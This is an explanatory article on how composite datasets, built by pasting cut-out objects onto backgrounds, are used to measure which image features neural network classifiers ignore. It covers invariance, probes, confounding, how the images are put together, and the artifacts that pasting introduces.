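# Pasted-object image datasets as a test of what neural networks learn to ignore

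## What it means for a network to ignore something, and why ordinary photographs cannot show it

A pasted-object image dataset is a collection of artificial pictures that researchers build to find out which features of an image a neural network responds to and which it ignores. To make each picture, called a composite, they cut an object out of a photograph, alter it at random (turn it, shift it, blur it or change its colours) and paste it onto a background from another photograph. Because they choose the object, the alteration and the background, they know which features of each composite bear on the correct answer, and they can change one feature while holding the others fixed. They use these datasets chiefly to study image classifiers, programs that give a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck".

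Here, a network "ignores" a feature if changing that feature in the picture does not change the numbers the network computes.

### Layers, representations and probes

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps, grouped into layers. The first layer works on the pixel values, each later layer works on the numbers from the layer before it, and the last produces one score per label. Training adjusts the constants in these steps, called weights, until the right label gets the highest score for most of the training images.

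Just before the last layer, the network has turned the picture into a list of numbers called the representation, which is typically 512 to 2,048 numbers long (Shifman and Weiss, 2024, *Lost in Translation*). Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, write the classifier as g(x) = g_cls(g_rep(x)), where g_rep turns the image x into a representation and g_cls turns the representation into a label.

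The split matters because developers often reuse g_rep with a new output layer. They train a network on one large task, freeze g_rep so that its weights no longer change, and replace the output layer with one trained for a different task. This reuse is called transfer. Speicher and colleagues also freeze g_rep for an experimental reason, because retraining it would change the property they want to measure.

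A new output layer can also be used for measurement. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fit a single linear layer, softmax(Wh + b), to predict a label from h, the numbers at some layer of a trained network. Softmax turns the scores Wh + b into probabilities. Alain and Bengio call the added layer a linear probe and compare it to a thermometer, because fitting W and b never changes the network. The fitting problem is also convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

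On ResNet-50, a widely used network, Alain and Bengio's probes for the network's own object categories misclassified 94% of validation images at the first point measured after the input and 31% at the last. The error fell because the category becomes easier for a linear layer to read out with depth, even though no layer can hold more information about the picture than the layer that feeds it. They illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout holds more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the danger in time.

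A researcher can also train a probe on labels the network was not trained on, such as the object's position or the direction of the light. Failure shows that no linear readout finds the feature, but the feature may still be present.

### Invariance, exact and approximate

Let t be a transformation, a defined change to the image such as a rotation by ten degrees. Speicher and colleagues call a network g invariant to t if

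g(t(x)) = g(x) for every image x,

and invariant to a set of transformations if the equation holds for each one in the set. Here g can stand for the whole classifier or for the representation alone, and the choice makes a large difference. If the representation stays the same, the label must too. The reverse does not follow, because a label is coarse and a representation can move some way before the label flips.

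Shifman and Weiss measured the gap on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. They cut a window of 224 by 224 pixels out of a slightly larger picture and slid it by one pixel, removing one column of pixels at one edge and adding one at the other. The label stayed the same in 97.6% of such shifts. To test the representation, they used it to look up the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, before and after the shift. The lookup returned the same picture in only about 85% of cases, and for roughly 40% of test images at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed the result. This is a severe test, since a tiny movement can swap the order of two almost equally similar pictures, but people can hardly see a one-pixel shift.

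Models that combine vision with language show a similar gap. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that text laid over an image altered the spatial structure of the representation even when the model's answer did not change. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), the part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that processes images appeared to keep its invariance to rotation, but the full model lost it. Researchers who claim invariance therefore have to specify which stage of the network they mean.

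The hardest part of the definition to meet is "for every image". *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) describes networks with added blurring whose predictions stayed steady under one-pixel shifts on images that resembled the training images. But when an image appeared at an unfamiliar size, a one-pixel shift changed the prediction about 15% of the time.

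Some of the causes lie in the networks' design. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so shifting the input should shift the output to match. But between layers it keeps only some of the values, which distorts fine detail in a way that depends on where the detail falls on the grid, an effect called aliasing. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and usually adds a code for position to each one, so its computation depends on position by design. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) rebuilt a transformer without the position code and filtered out nearly all the aliasing. After a random whole-pixel shift, the original kept its label for 91.4% of images and the rebuilt one for 99.5%, at almost the same accuracy (82.0% against 81.8%). The shifts wrapped around, so pixels that left one side re-entered on the other, which is an easier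 case than a moving camera.

Even the rebuilt network does not satisfy the equation exactly. Invariance is therefore a matter of degree in practice, and researchers need to measure how far a representation moves, for example with the sensitivity score of Speicher and colleagues.

### Ignoring that helps and ignoring that harms

Moving a cup across a table doesn't change what it is. A classifier that represents the cup the same way in every position needs to learn only one rule for it, while one whose representation changes with position has to learn the same rule many times.

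Electron microscopy is a practical example. *AutoRASOR* (2026), which describes an automatic microscope operator, notes that DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, encodes the position of each patch. That may be useful in ordinary photographs, but a micrograph is mostly texture, and a grain of material means the same thing wherever it appears. *What DINO saw* (2026) found that the position signal causes the most trouble when labelled data are scarce. With enough examples, a linear probe learns to disregard it. On a task of outlining objects, the probe's overlap score was 0.760 when the picture was shifted so that it wrapped around at the edges, against 0.762 for the unaltered picture. With few or no examples, the position signal does not average out.

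Ignoring a change does harm when a later task depends on it. If g_rep(t(x)) = g_rep(x), later layers receive the same numbers for x and t(x), so no amount of training can make them distinguish the two. A robot that has to pick up a cup needs the cup's position, even though ignoring that position helped the classifier.

*An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (2025) reduces this to a toy model with two features. Alice trains a model to tell cats from dogs, which depends only on the first feature. Bob wants to reuse it to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones, which depends only on the second. If the two features are uncorrelated, Alice's model drops the second and is useless to Bob. If they are strongly correlated, in either direction, Bob does well because he can use the first feature to predict the second. The toy model is small and nearly linear, so experiments are needed to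 show whether deep networks discard unneeded features as thoroughly.

### What a collection of photographs leaves out

CIFAR-10, one of the standard collections of photographs, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the binary version stores each image as one byte for the label and 3,072 bytes for the pixels. The label can identify a cat, but no byte records where the cat is in the frame or which way it faces. Speicher and colleagues point out that this rules out a test for invariance to the cat's position, because the test requires pairs of images that differ only in position.

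A program can shift or rotate a whole photograph, but the background moves with the cat, so the cat still sits on whatever it sat on before.

A model can score well on photographs without being invariant. Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008) made this point in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?* with a deliberately crude model, a bank of edge filters with no mechanism for coping with changes in position, size or pose. It scored 67% on Caltech101, then a standard test with 102 categories, matching or beating the best published systems. The researchers then rendered cars and planes from 3D models, varying position, size and pose by known amounts. On this two-category test, the same model's score fell towards 50%, the level expected from guessing. The weakness had not shown on Caltech101 because people had framed most of the pictures so that objects sat in predictable places, and because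 backgrounds were correlated with categories.

This second fault is harder to fix, and a well-known example shows why. For *Why Should I Trust You?*, a 2016 paper on explaining classifiers' predictions, researchers trained a classifier on 20 photographs picked by hand so that every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or light ground at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal's colour or pose. The researchers had made it a bad classifier on purpose, to see whether people would notice. Of 27 graduate students trained in machine learning, 12 mentioned snow after looking at ten of its predictions, and 25 did after also seeing which parts of the image had led to the prediction.

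Speicher and colleagues reverse the animals in the example and suppose that every husky was photographed on snow. If the wolves were all photographed on grass, two rules would separate the animals. The rule "if it has a husky's build, answer husky" uses the core cue, the feature that defines the label. The rule "if there is snow, answer husky" uses a spurious cue, one that only happens to go with the label in the training data. Both rules give the right answer on every photograph in the collection, so they have the same accuracy, and nothing in the training signal favours the first. Statisticians call this confounding, because the two factors vary together and their effects cannot be separated.

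Confounding also spoils measurements of the representation. If the list of numbers for a husky photograph is far from the list for a wolf photograph, the distance may come from the animal, the background or both.

More photographs from the same source do not help, because people keep photographing huskies in snow. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) makes the same argument with cows. Networks trained on pictures of cows in grassland fail to recognise cows on a beach. The paper also warns that even very large collections usually contain many such regularities.

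### Random assignment

Composite images can avoid such coincidences through randomization, as drug trials do. In a trial, a coin toss decides who gets the drug, so age or wealth can line up with the treatment only by accident. Similarly, the maker of a composite picks the object, the transformation and the background independently, so snow is as likely behind a wolf as behind a husky. If half the animals are huskies and half the backgrounds are snow, the snow rule falls to 50% correct while the husky rule stays at 100%. Twenty random draws can easily come out lopsided by chance, but this is unlikely with 50,000, the size of the training sets that Speicher and colleagues use.

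Randomising makes the spurious cue useless during training. To measure what a network ignores, the dataset's maker produces two composites with the same object and background that differ only in the transformation. Any difference between the network's representations of the two then comes from that transformation.

Vision scientists use the same method to test living subjects. For *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior*, researchers showed marmosets four objects (a camel, a wrench, a rhino and a leg) at random positions, angles and sizes on randomly chosen natural backgrounds, so that the monkeys could not rely on a simple regularity to identify them. *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition*, which compares people and networks, explains that invariance can be studied by itself once the object and its background context no longer depend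 on each other.

Speicher and colleagues grant that photographs randomised in a laboratory would lose much of their realism. Pinto and colleagues, however, argued that synthetic images may in many ways be more natural than snapshots, because the same number of images covers more of the variation found in the world. Both can be true, because the first claim concerns how a single picture looks and the second concerns how much the pictures differ from one another.

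### Forerunners, 2004 to 2015

Pasting objects onto unrelated backgrounds is an older technique than the deep networks it is now used to test. In *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*, LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004) painted 50 toys a uniform green and photographed them on a turntable. They extracted a mask marking which pixels belonged to each toy, then pasted the toy and its shadow, in grey, onto randomly picked backgrounds. This left shape as the only reliable clue to what the toy was. Their dataset, NORB, served mainly to compare the error rates of learning methods.

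Ten years later, researchers were asking what a trained network keeps. In *Learning Deep Object Detectors from 3D Models*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2014) studied AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network. They used computer graphics because texture and background are hard to isolate in ordinary images, as they explained in a two-page summary, *What Do Deep CNNs Learn About Objects?* (2015). They rendered 3D models of 20 kinds of object with and without realistic texture, colour and background, trained object detectors on AlexNet's last hidden layer, and tested the detectors on real photographs. They counted the representation as invariant to a cue if leaving that cue out of the training pictures did not make the detectors perform worse.

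A network already tuned to the detection task reached 30.1% average precision with plain grey objects on white and 28.9% with fully textured objects on real backgrounds. Peng and colleagues concluded that the tuned network was largely invariant to texture, colour and background. However, it did 6 to 9 points worse with grey objects on real backgrounds, perhaps because the objects did not stand out, so the network could do without texture only when the background was plain. Halving the number of 3D models, which reduced the variety of shapes, lowered average precision by about 5.5 points.

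Borji, Izadi and Itti (2015), in *What can we learn about CNNs*, used a turntable again, on a far larger scale. Their dataset, since known as iLab-20M, shows toy vehicles at 8 rotations and 11 camera heights, under 5 lighting conditions and at 3 focus settings, which gives 1,320 images per toy on each background and over 22 million in all. They trained simple classifiers, similar to probes, on two layers of AlexNet. The classifiers predicted the toy's category about equally well from both layers, but predicted lighting, rotation and camera angle clearly better from the earlier one. The network had therefore discarded much of the information irrelevant to category by the later layer.

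Peng and colleagues gathered about 40 scenes to suit each category, such as blue sky for aeroplanes and water for boats. Borji and colleagues put boats on water and cars on roads, so neither of these later projects randomised the background. Speicher and colleagues did so in their Transforms-2D datasets, pasting cut-out photographs of real objects from an earlier collection, SI-Score, onto randomly chosen nature scenes.

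## How the images are put together

Speicher and colleagues define a Transforms-2D dataset by a set of objects O and a set of transformations T, and write it D(O, T). To make one image, their program

- draws an object o from O, with every object equally likely;
- draws a transformation t from T;
- draws a background b from a fixed set of photographs, with every background equally likely;
- transforms the object, pastes it onto the background and outputs the result, b(t(o)), with the label o.

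The three draws are independent. What such a dataset can test depends on where the objects and backgrounds come from, what T contains and how the program pastes the objects.

### Objects and masks

The objects come from SI-Score, which Djolonga, Yung and colleagues built for *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). The team started with OpenImages, a large collection of photographs that comes with masks. They kept only kinds of object that also appear in ImageNet, the 1,000-category collection that developers use to train most image classifiers, so that anyone can test a finished classifier without retraining it. They dropped objects tagged as partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the photograph, and removed badly incomplete or mislabelled ones by hand. This left 614 objects in 62 categories, although Speicher and colleagues found only 61 categories in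 the public version.

Explicit rules can help select the objects. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, took objects from COCO, another collection with outlined objects. Li accepted an object only if it lay at least two pixels inside the photograph, measured at least 96 pixels along its longer side and filled at least a quarter of the box around it. Of 24,522 candidates, 7,410 passed, and keeping only the largest from each photograph left 3,198. Filters like these favour large, whole, compact objects, which are probably easier to recognise than the average object in a photograph.

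Software can also draw the masks. In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) gave a segmentation program the name of the object and its broader category (for example, "sorrel" and "horse") and collected up to three candidate masks per photograph. They scored the masks with six trained classifiers, preferring those for which the classifiers recognised the cut-out but not the rest of the photograph. They needed a fast method because they were making training images for all of ImageNet. In a test set, the same scoring would favour cut-outs that existing classifiers handle well.

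### Cleaning the backgrounds

If the background behind a pasted sock contains a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" has not really made a mistake. Djolonga and colleagues therefore went through nature photographs from the stock-photo site Pexels and removed those with a prominent object, such as a single animal or person. They kept 867 photographs, which Transforms-2D also uses.

Li cut backgrounds out of larger photographs instead. Each is the largest square in which a single material, such as grass or sky, covers at least 90% of the pixels and no annotated object appears. The backgrounds are labeled by material, so Li can compare a car on sky with a car on sea.

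Researchers who want an object's original scene without the object have to erase it and fill the hole with invented pixels, which is called inpainting. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, made 1,137 backgrounds this way from ImageNet photographs. Automatic filling often produced repeated textures and impossible structures or left bits of the object behind, so they manually chose the region to erase, repeated the filling where necessary and kept only results that passed inspection. *Corner Cases* (2025) describes widening each mask before inpainting so that the object's edge does not bleed into the filled area. The filled backgrounds still held clues to the erased object's category.

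Some of those clues come from the scene itself rather than from poor erasing, since an empty stretch of reef still suggests a fish. When Bersch and colleagues tested six classifiers on the inpainted backgrounds alone, the classifiers identified the missing object's category 13.3% of the time on average, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 categories.

Datasets also differ in whether training and test images share backgrounds. Transforms-2D uses the same 867 backgrounds for both. Each appears about 58 times in the 50,000 training images, so a high test score shows that the network can ignore backgrounds it has already seen, but is weaker evidence that it can ignore new ones. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a composite set that splits the backgrounds 80/20, so that no test background appears in training.

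### Transforming the object

Speicher and colleagues use 18 types of transformation in three families. Geometric transformations move or reshape the object, photometric ones change its colours, and corruptions degrade its quality. The table lists their parameters.

| Geometric | Photometric | Corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by 0–50% of the image size, in x and y | Hue change between −0.5 and 0.5 | Gaussian blur, 7-pixel kernel, σ between 0.1 and 1.5 |
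| Rotate by 0–360° | Brightness change between −1 and 1 | Gaussian noise, mean 0, σ = 1, half the time |
| Scale to 40–100% | Convert to grey, half the time | Pixelate to half resolution, half the time |
| Shear by −50° to 50°, in x and y | Posterize to 1 bit, half the time | Elastic distortion, α = 150, half the time |
| Flip vertically, half the time | Invert colours, half the time | Erase a 14 × 14 pixel square, half the time |
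| Flip horizontally, half the time | Sharpen by a factor of 7, half the time | Contrast change between −1 and 1 |

A dataset normally uses only a few of these types. For their main comparison, Speicher and colleagues picked three at random, from 816 possible combinations. If T consists of the types T⁽¹⁾ to T⁽ᵏ⁾, the program draws a new transformation of each type for each image and applies them in order, for instance a particular shift followed by a particular rotation.

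Several of the settings are severe. A square of 14 by 14 pixels covers about a fifth of a 32 by 32 image, and posterizing to one bit leaves two levels per colour channel, or eight colours. The geometric changes are two-dimensional. Rotation turns a photograph of a banana within the plane of the picture and never shows the banana's other side, whereas NORB used a turntable to show its toys from different sides. A network that ignores "rotation" in Transforms-2D may therefore still respond strongly to a change of viewpoint.

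Because t acts on the object before the pasting, the background stays unchanged. Transforming the whole image, t(b(o)), is a different test. Rotating a whole photograph also tilts the horizon, which a network could use to work out the angle, whereas if only the object turns, the object is the only evidence of the angle. Similarly, a network can correct a uniformly darkened photograph by rescaling all the pixels, but the same correction fails for a dark object in a normally lit scene. However, blurring only the object makes it stand out from the sharp scene, which may help a network find it.

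*SI-SCORE* (Yung, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) calls these object-level and image-level factors. A factor of variation is any property that the dataset's maker can set independently. The distinction matters for one of Speicher and colleagues' checks. They wanted to repeat their experiments on CIFAR photographs, which have no masks, so they applied the 18 transformations to the whole image. The CIFAR experiments therefore test a related treatment and are not an exact repetition, even when the two sets of results agree.

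In ForAug, Nauen and colleagues calculate a pasted object's size from the share of the picture it filled in its own photograph and the share the erased object filled in the background's photograph, then vary the result by up to 30%. This makes sense for training images because it avoids giant insects, but an object's size is still a clue to its category.

### Blending

At each position in the image, the program combines the object and the background according to the mask:

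pixel = m × object + (1 − m) × background.

The mask value m is 1 inside the object and 0 outside it. Along the outline, m can be between 0 and 1, which mixes the two pictures. The program has to shift, turn and resize the mask together with the object, or it would cut along the wrong line.

Li gives the version that a computer carries out on whole numbers. With object level u, background level v and mask level a, all between 0 and 255, the new level is the integer part of

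(a·u + (255 − a)·v + 127) / 255.

Adding 127 makes the division round to the nearest whole number instead of always rounding down. For example, an edge pixel might have a mask level of 204 (m = 0.8), an object level of 200 and a background level of 50. The numerator is then 40,800 + 2,550 + 127 = 43,477. Dividing by 255 and dropping the remainder gives 170, the same as 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50.

A mask that contains only zeros and ones gives a hard, stepped outline, and a classifier may react to the outline itself. To avoid this, Li resizes such a mask to get in-between values, while Nauen and colleagues blur the mask by a random amount to make the cut less visible.

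Transforms-2D images measure 32 by 32 pixels, like those in CIFAR. Speicher and colleagues chose this size because it leaves enough detail to tell the objects apart and makes training fast. Images this small cannot hold fine texture, so researchers cannot use them to test whether a network ignores it. The program can also produce larger images.

### What the label commits the experimenter to

SI-Score has about ten photographs per category, but Speicher and colleagues use only the one whose file name comes first alphabetically, so that every difference in an object's appearance comes from a transformation they chose. With ten different bananas, two composites labelled "banana" could also differ in ripeness or camera angle.

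The drawback is that the class "banana" contains only altered copies of one picture of a banana. A network can get every answer right by learning one brown spot, provided the spot survives the transformations, without learning what bananas have in common. Results from Transforms-2D are therefore about recognising altered copies of a known picture. The standard datasets cannot show whether a network that ignores rotation for one banana also ignores it for another. A richer version could be built from Hugging Face's *Transforms-2D Base Dataset*, which holds the cut-outs and backgrounds and has several photographs for each class.

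With 30 objects and 50,000 training images, each object appears about 1,667 times, on nearly all of the 867 backgrounds. Because the backgrounds are random, they never help identify the object, so training pushes the network to ignore them, whatever T contains. This applies even to the baseline networks that Speicher and colleagues trained without any transformations, such as rotation or blur. Measuring the effect of random backgrounds would require a matching dataset in which each object keeps a single background, and the Transforms-2D rule has no setting for that.

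### SI-Score's fixed grid

SI-Score is purely a test set, and its makers chose every size, position and angle in advance. They gave each of the 614 objects two randomly chosen backgrounds, which makes 1,228 pairs, and ran every pair through the same list of settings. There are three lists:

- **Size:** the object stands upright in the centre and covers from 1% to 100% of the image area, in steps of 1%.
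- **Location:** the object is upright, covers 20% of the area and appears at 21 × 21 = 441 positions.
- **Rotation:** the object is in the centre, at 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the image size, and turns from 1 to 341 degrees in steps of 20, which gives 18 angles.

Djolonga and colleagues count 92,884 images for size, 479,184 for location and 39,540 for rotation, a total of 611,608. But TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 541,548 location images, the number a complete grid should have (1,228 × 441), which brings the released total to 673,972.

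The rotation set is much smaller than its grid. Multiplying out the settings gives

614 objects × 2 backgrounds × 4 sizes × 18 angles = 88,416 images.

Djolonga and colleagues then kept only the images in which at least 95% of the object was inside the frame. This left 39,540 images, or 45%.

The filter removes more images of large objects when they are long and thin. For example, in a square picture with sides of length 1, a square tile and a bar four times as long as it is wide could each cover half the area. The tile's sides would be 0.71 long and its diagonal 1, so it would fit at every angle. The bar would be 1.41 long, the same as the picture's diagonal, and at most about 88% of it could be inside. The filter would keep all 18 rotated images of the tile and none of the bar. If the bar covered only 20% of the picture, it would be 0.89 long and fit at every angle.

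Long objects therefore disappear from the rotation set as size increases, and compact ones remain. If a classifier's average accuracy changes as object size goes from 20% to 80% of the area, part of the change may come from averaging over different objects. The filter also removes some objects at certain angles only. At 80% of the area, a round object passes at every angle, but the tile passes at 1 degree and fails at 41. Object, size and angle were independent in the original grid, and the filter partly removes that independence.

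A researcher can fix this by averaging only over objects that pass at every setting, but this excludes the long ones. Another way is to measure size by length, as Li does by scaling each object until its longer side spans 134 pixels of a canvas 224 pixels wide. Even a square object then fits at any angle, because its diagonal is 190 pixels. But a bar then covers much less area than a tile, so the experimenter has to decide whether "the same size" means the same area or the same length.

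Djolonga and colleagues did not apply the filter to the location set because it would have removed almost every position near an edge, so all 614 objects appear at all 441 positions. An object centred on a corner of the picture may be only a quarter visible, and if a classifier fails there, the cause may be the position or the missing parts. They report similar results after dropping objects that were less than 50% or less than 75% visible. This is reassuring, though an object with a quarter missing still passes the 75% cutoff.

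Imbalance can arise even without a filter. Bersch and colleagues tested whether classifiers do worse as the background becomes less related to the object, and they also limited the width and height of pasted objects. They checked 18 properties of their composites, such as the object's area and the complexity of its outline, against the distance in meaning between object and background. No correlation exceeded 0.027, so the size limits had caused little imbalance. Differences in difficulty between cut-outs were a bigger problem. Accuracy fell by 14.5 percentage points from the most related backgrounds to the least related, but by only 9.9 points after adjusting for position, size, background and cut-out. Adjusting for the cut-out accounted for almost all of the difference between those two figures, which suggests that harder objects had appeared more often on less related backgrounds.

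### Random draws or a full grid

A full grid allows exact comparisons because the same sock appears on the same hillside at all 441 positions, so a researcher can map where a classifier succeeds. But each SI-Score grid varies only one or two factors and keeps the rest fixed. Objects in the location set are always upright, and objects in the rotation set are always centred, so no image shows a rotated object near an edge. Researchers therefore cannot use SI-Score to test whether rotating and moving an object together lowers accuracy by more than the sum of the separate effects.

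Larger grids soon become impractical because the numbers of settings multiply. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) uses dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes. Its full grid of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 × 32 positions has a manageable 737,280 images. For Transforms-2D, ten settings for each of three transformation types would give 1,000 combinations, or about 53 million images across 61 objects and 867 backgrounds. With all 18 types, there would be 10¹⁸ combinations for each pairing of object and background.

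Random draws avoid the problem, because 50,000 images can vary everything at once and an angle can take any value between 0 and 360 degrees. With 30 objects, the number of images per object typically differs from 1,667 by only about 40, which hardly affects averages. But a given object appears on a given background only about twice in the whole training set, too rarely to draw conclusions about that pair.

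Some designs fall in between. Li took 8 kinds of object and 8 kinds of background, with 100 pictures of each kind. Crossing every object picture with every background picture would take 640,000 composites. Li made 6,400, matching pictures at random but using each object picture once on every kind of background and each background picture once behind every kind of object. Li's comparison of trucks on sea with trucks on grass therefore uses the same 100 trucks. Bersch and colleagues had 1,137 backgrounds and 12,321 cut-outs, enough for 14,008,977 pairs. They combined 260 of the backgrounds with up to four cut-outs from each of 918 categories, placed at random sizes and positions, which made 953,862 composites.

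Sarkar uses a fractional factorial design, a method from the statistics of experiments that runs only a carefully chosen part of the grid. Five factors with two settings each have 32 combinations, and Sarkar's example uses 8. These 8 runs can separate the effects of the five factors from one another, but they are too few to separate each factor's effect from the joint effects of pairs of other factors, so the estimates are reliable only if those joint effects are small.

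The number of images in a grid can also overstate the evidence. SI-Score's location set has more than half a million images but only 1,228 pairs of object and background. If a background happens to suit an object, that affects all 441 images of the pair. Li had a milder form of this problem because each photograph went into eight composites, and so estimated the uncertainty by resampling the photographs rather than the composites.

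Grids and random draws both rely on each setting changing only one thing. Sarkar tested what happens when this is false, using a generator of coloured shapes in which the drawing style also changed the size. Rough shapes came out 30% larger and sketchy ones 21% smaller. Sarkar measured the effect of each factor with the F-statistic, which compares how much a network's error varies between the factor's settings with how much it varies within them. Compared with a clean generator, the F-statistic rose from 2.4 to 7.1 for style and fell from 11.4 to 3.6 for size, so part of the effect of size now looked like an effect of style. Transforms-2D may have a similar problem, since a shift of up to half the image can push part of an object out of the frame. A network that performs well despite such shifts has learned to recognise fragments as well as to ignore position.

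## When the pasting itself changes the answer

Pasting can also change more than the experimenter intends. Suppose someone cuts a dog out of a photograph of a lawn and pastes it onto a beach. The background changes as planned, but other things may change with it:

- The dog's outline may be too sharp, or stepped like a staircase.
- The sun may shine on the dog from the left and on the beach from the right.
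- The dog may look blurrier than the beach because the program enlarged it.
- A mask that is slightly too wide brings a fringe of grass along.
- The dog may be as tall as the lifeguard's hut.
- The dog's shadow stays behind on the lawn, so the dog seems to float.

LeCun and colleagues avoided the last problem in NORB by pasting each toy together with its shadow. Most later datasets use objects from ordinary photographs and leave out the shadows.

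These faults do not always spoil an experiment. Suppose a rough outline lowers a classifier's accuracy by 5 percentage points on every background. The measured difference between dogs on beaches and dogs on snow is still correct, because both figures are 5 points too low. The difference is wrong when the size of the drop depends on what is being compared. An aeroplane cut out of a blue sky may carry a thin blue fringe, which vanishes against another sky but shows up against a brick wall. If the classifier does worse on the wall, some of the drop may come from the fringe. Tests of object size have a similar weakness, since enlarging a small cut-out also blurs it.

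### Learning the seam

A network trained on composites may learn to look for signs of pasting. The classic evidence comes from *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017). Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert pasted cut-outs of particular grocery products, such as one brand of rice, onto photographs of indoor scenes and trained a detector to find them. They then tested it on real photographs of kitchens, which have no seams around the products, so a detector that had learned to look for seams should do badly.

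They compared several ways of blending the object into the scene. Gaussian blurring softens the object's outline, while Poisson blending smooths the edges and also changes the object's lighting. The scores are average precision, averaged over 11 products. Average precision is higher when a detector finds more of the products and raises fewer false alarms.

| Training images | Average precision (%) |
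|---|---|
| No blending | 65.9 |
| Gaussian blurring only | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending only | 58.4 |
| All blending methods | 72.4 |
| All methods, with each scene repeated under different blending | 73.7 |
| The same, plus pasted objects that are not targets | 76.2 |

Smoother edges alone did not reliably help. Poisson blending made the detector worse. Gaussian blurring gave a 3-point gain, but this came mostly from one product, a can of crisps whose score rose from 38.7 to 65.7, while seven of the 11 products did slightly worse. Mixing the methods helped nine of the 11. According to Dwibedi and colleagues, when the same scene appears with several kinds of seam, the seam is no longer a reliable clue, so the detector has to learn what the product looks like. The last row fits this explanation, because once other objects are pasted in too, a seam no longer indicates a target.

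The evidence is indirect, however, because varied blending also makes the training images more diverse, which often helps in itself, and extra objects make the scenes more like real kitchens. The detector also used VGG-16, a 2014 network design, so the effect may be a different size in current models.

The danger is different in Transforms-2D. Every image contains one pasted object, so the presence of a seam doesn't distinguish a sock from a banana. But each class has only one cut-out, so any flaw in its mask appears in every image of that class, even though the backgrounds are random. A network could in principle recognise the banana by a few leftover pixels of the table it was photographed on.

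More recent evidence suggests that moderate flaws in the masks do limited damage. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* describes training the image-processing part of CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, to give a bird the same representation on many random backgrounds. The researchers then deliberately damaged the training masks and measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handled worst. This accuracy was 91.6% with good masks, 89.9% with masks widened by 15 pixels, 90.5% with masks shrunk by 21 pixels, and 82.5% with plain rectangles, which include much of the old background. The paper recommends cutting into the bird over leaving a border of background around it, but the difference between those two results is smaller than the variation between training runs.

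The test images in that comparison were also composites. In a separate test on real photographs of animals, the training raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy by more than 10 points, so the network must have learned something besides the seams left by pasting.

### Controls that keep the paste and change something else

A paste control is an image made with the same cutting and pasting as the experimental images, but with the object's original background or a matching one. If a classifier does worse on the experimental images than on the controls, pasting alone is less likely to be the cause.

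One option is to paste the object into the background of another image from the same class, such as a dog into the scene behind a different dog. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) made such a set, MIXED-SAME, in *Noise or Signal* to compare with composites whose backgrounds come from random classes. Both sets have rough edges and small traces of the old background, so the effects of these flaws largely cancel when one accuracy is subtracted from the other.

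The control matters because recomposing an image can itself lower accuracy a lot. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labelled 96.2% of the original photographs correctly but only 82.3% of the MIXED-SAME images. Anyone who compared random backgrounds directly with the originals would have counted this 14-point drop as reliance on the background. Seams don't explain the whole drop, though. The dataset has only nine broad classes, so a "same-class" background for a car can come from a photograph of another kind of vehicle. The object and its new background can also clash in light, scale and viewpoint.

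Xiao and colleagues also found that images meant to show only the background contained information about the object, because the size of the rectangle covering it was a clue. On these images, a network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% and one trained on objects with random backgrounds scored about 15%, compared with 11% for guessing.

Another option is to remove the scene altogether. Bersch and colleagues pasted their objects onto a black background, a white one and 1/f noise, a random pattern in which coarse detail is stronger than fine detail, much as in natural photographs. Accuracy was about 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs and varied little between the three backgrounds. A pale object has a stark outline on black and a faint one on white, so if edge contrast were the main problem, one might expect larger differences. But averaging over many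 objects could hide opposite effects on pale and dark ones.

A plain background removes misleading scenery, but it also makes the object unusually easy to pick out. Li pasted objects onto flat grey and onto eight kinds of real background. For 58 of the 64 combinations of object and background, the average accuracy of 20 classifiers was lower than on grey. It was 5.5 points lower even for aeroplanes on sky, where the background should not mislead. Grey images therefore seem to be easier to classify, which makes them a poor baseline for measuring the effect of backgrounds. Li mainly compares two sets of composites that show the same objects and backgrounds in different combinations.

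### Softening the outline or cutting it back

Experimenters can also vary the seam and check whether the result changes. Li did this to test the study's main finding, that some combinations of object and background are harder than random ones even for classifiers that were not used to choose them.

First, Li blurred the masks with a 2-pixel Gaussian filter. The loss of accuracy on the hard combinations went from 6.5 points to 6.2, a change well within the sampling error. Blurring removes the sharp step at the outline, but it also spreads the mask a few pixels outwards, which leaves a faint halo of the object's old surroundings.

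Li then shrank the masks by 1 pixel, which removes a thin fringe of old background and a little of the object. In this test, which used a slightly different group of classifiers and a different baseline, the loss went from 6.6 points to 6.8, a change that is again within the sampling error.

The two edits have opposite side effects and neither changed the result much, so a fringe one pixel wide is probably not what makes an aeroplane hard to recognise in front of a building. Neither edit changes the lighting or the sharpness of the object, or adds the missing shadow.

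### Adjusting for what can be measured

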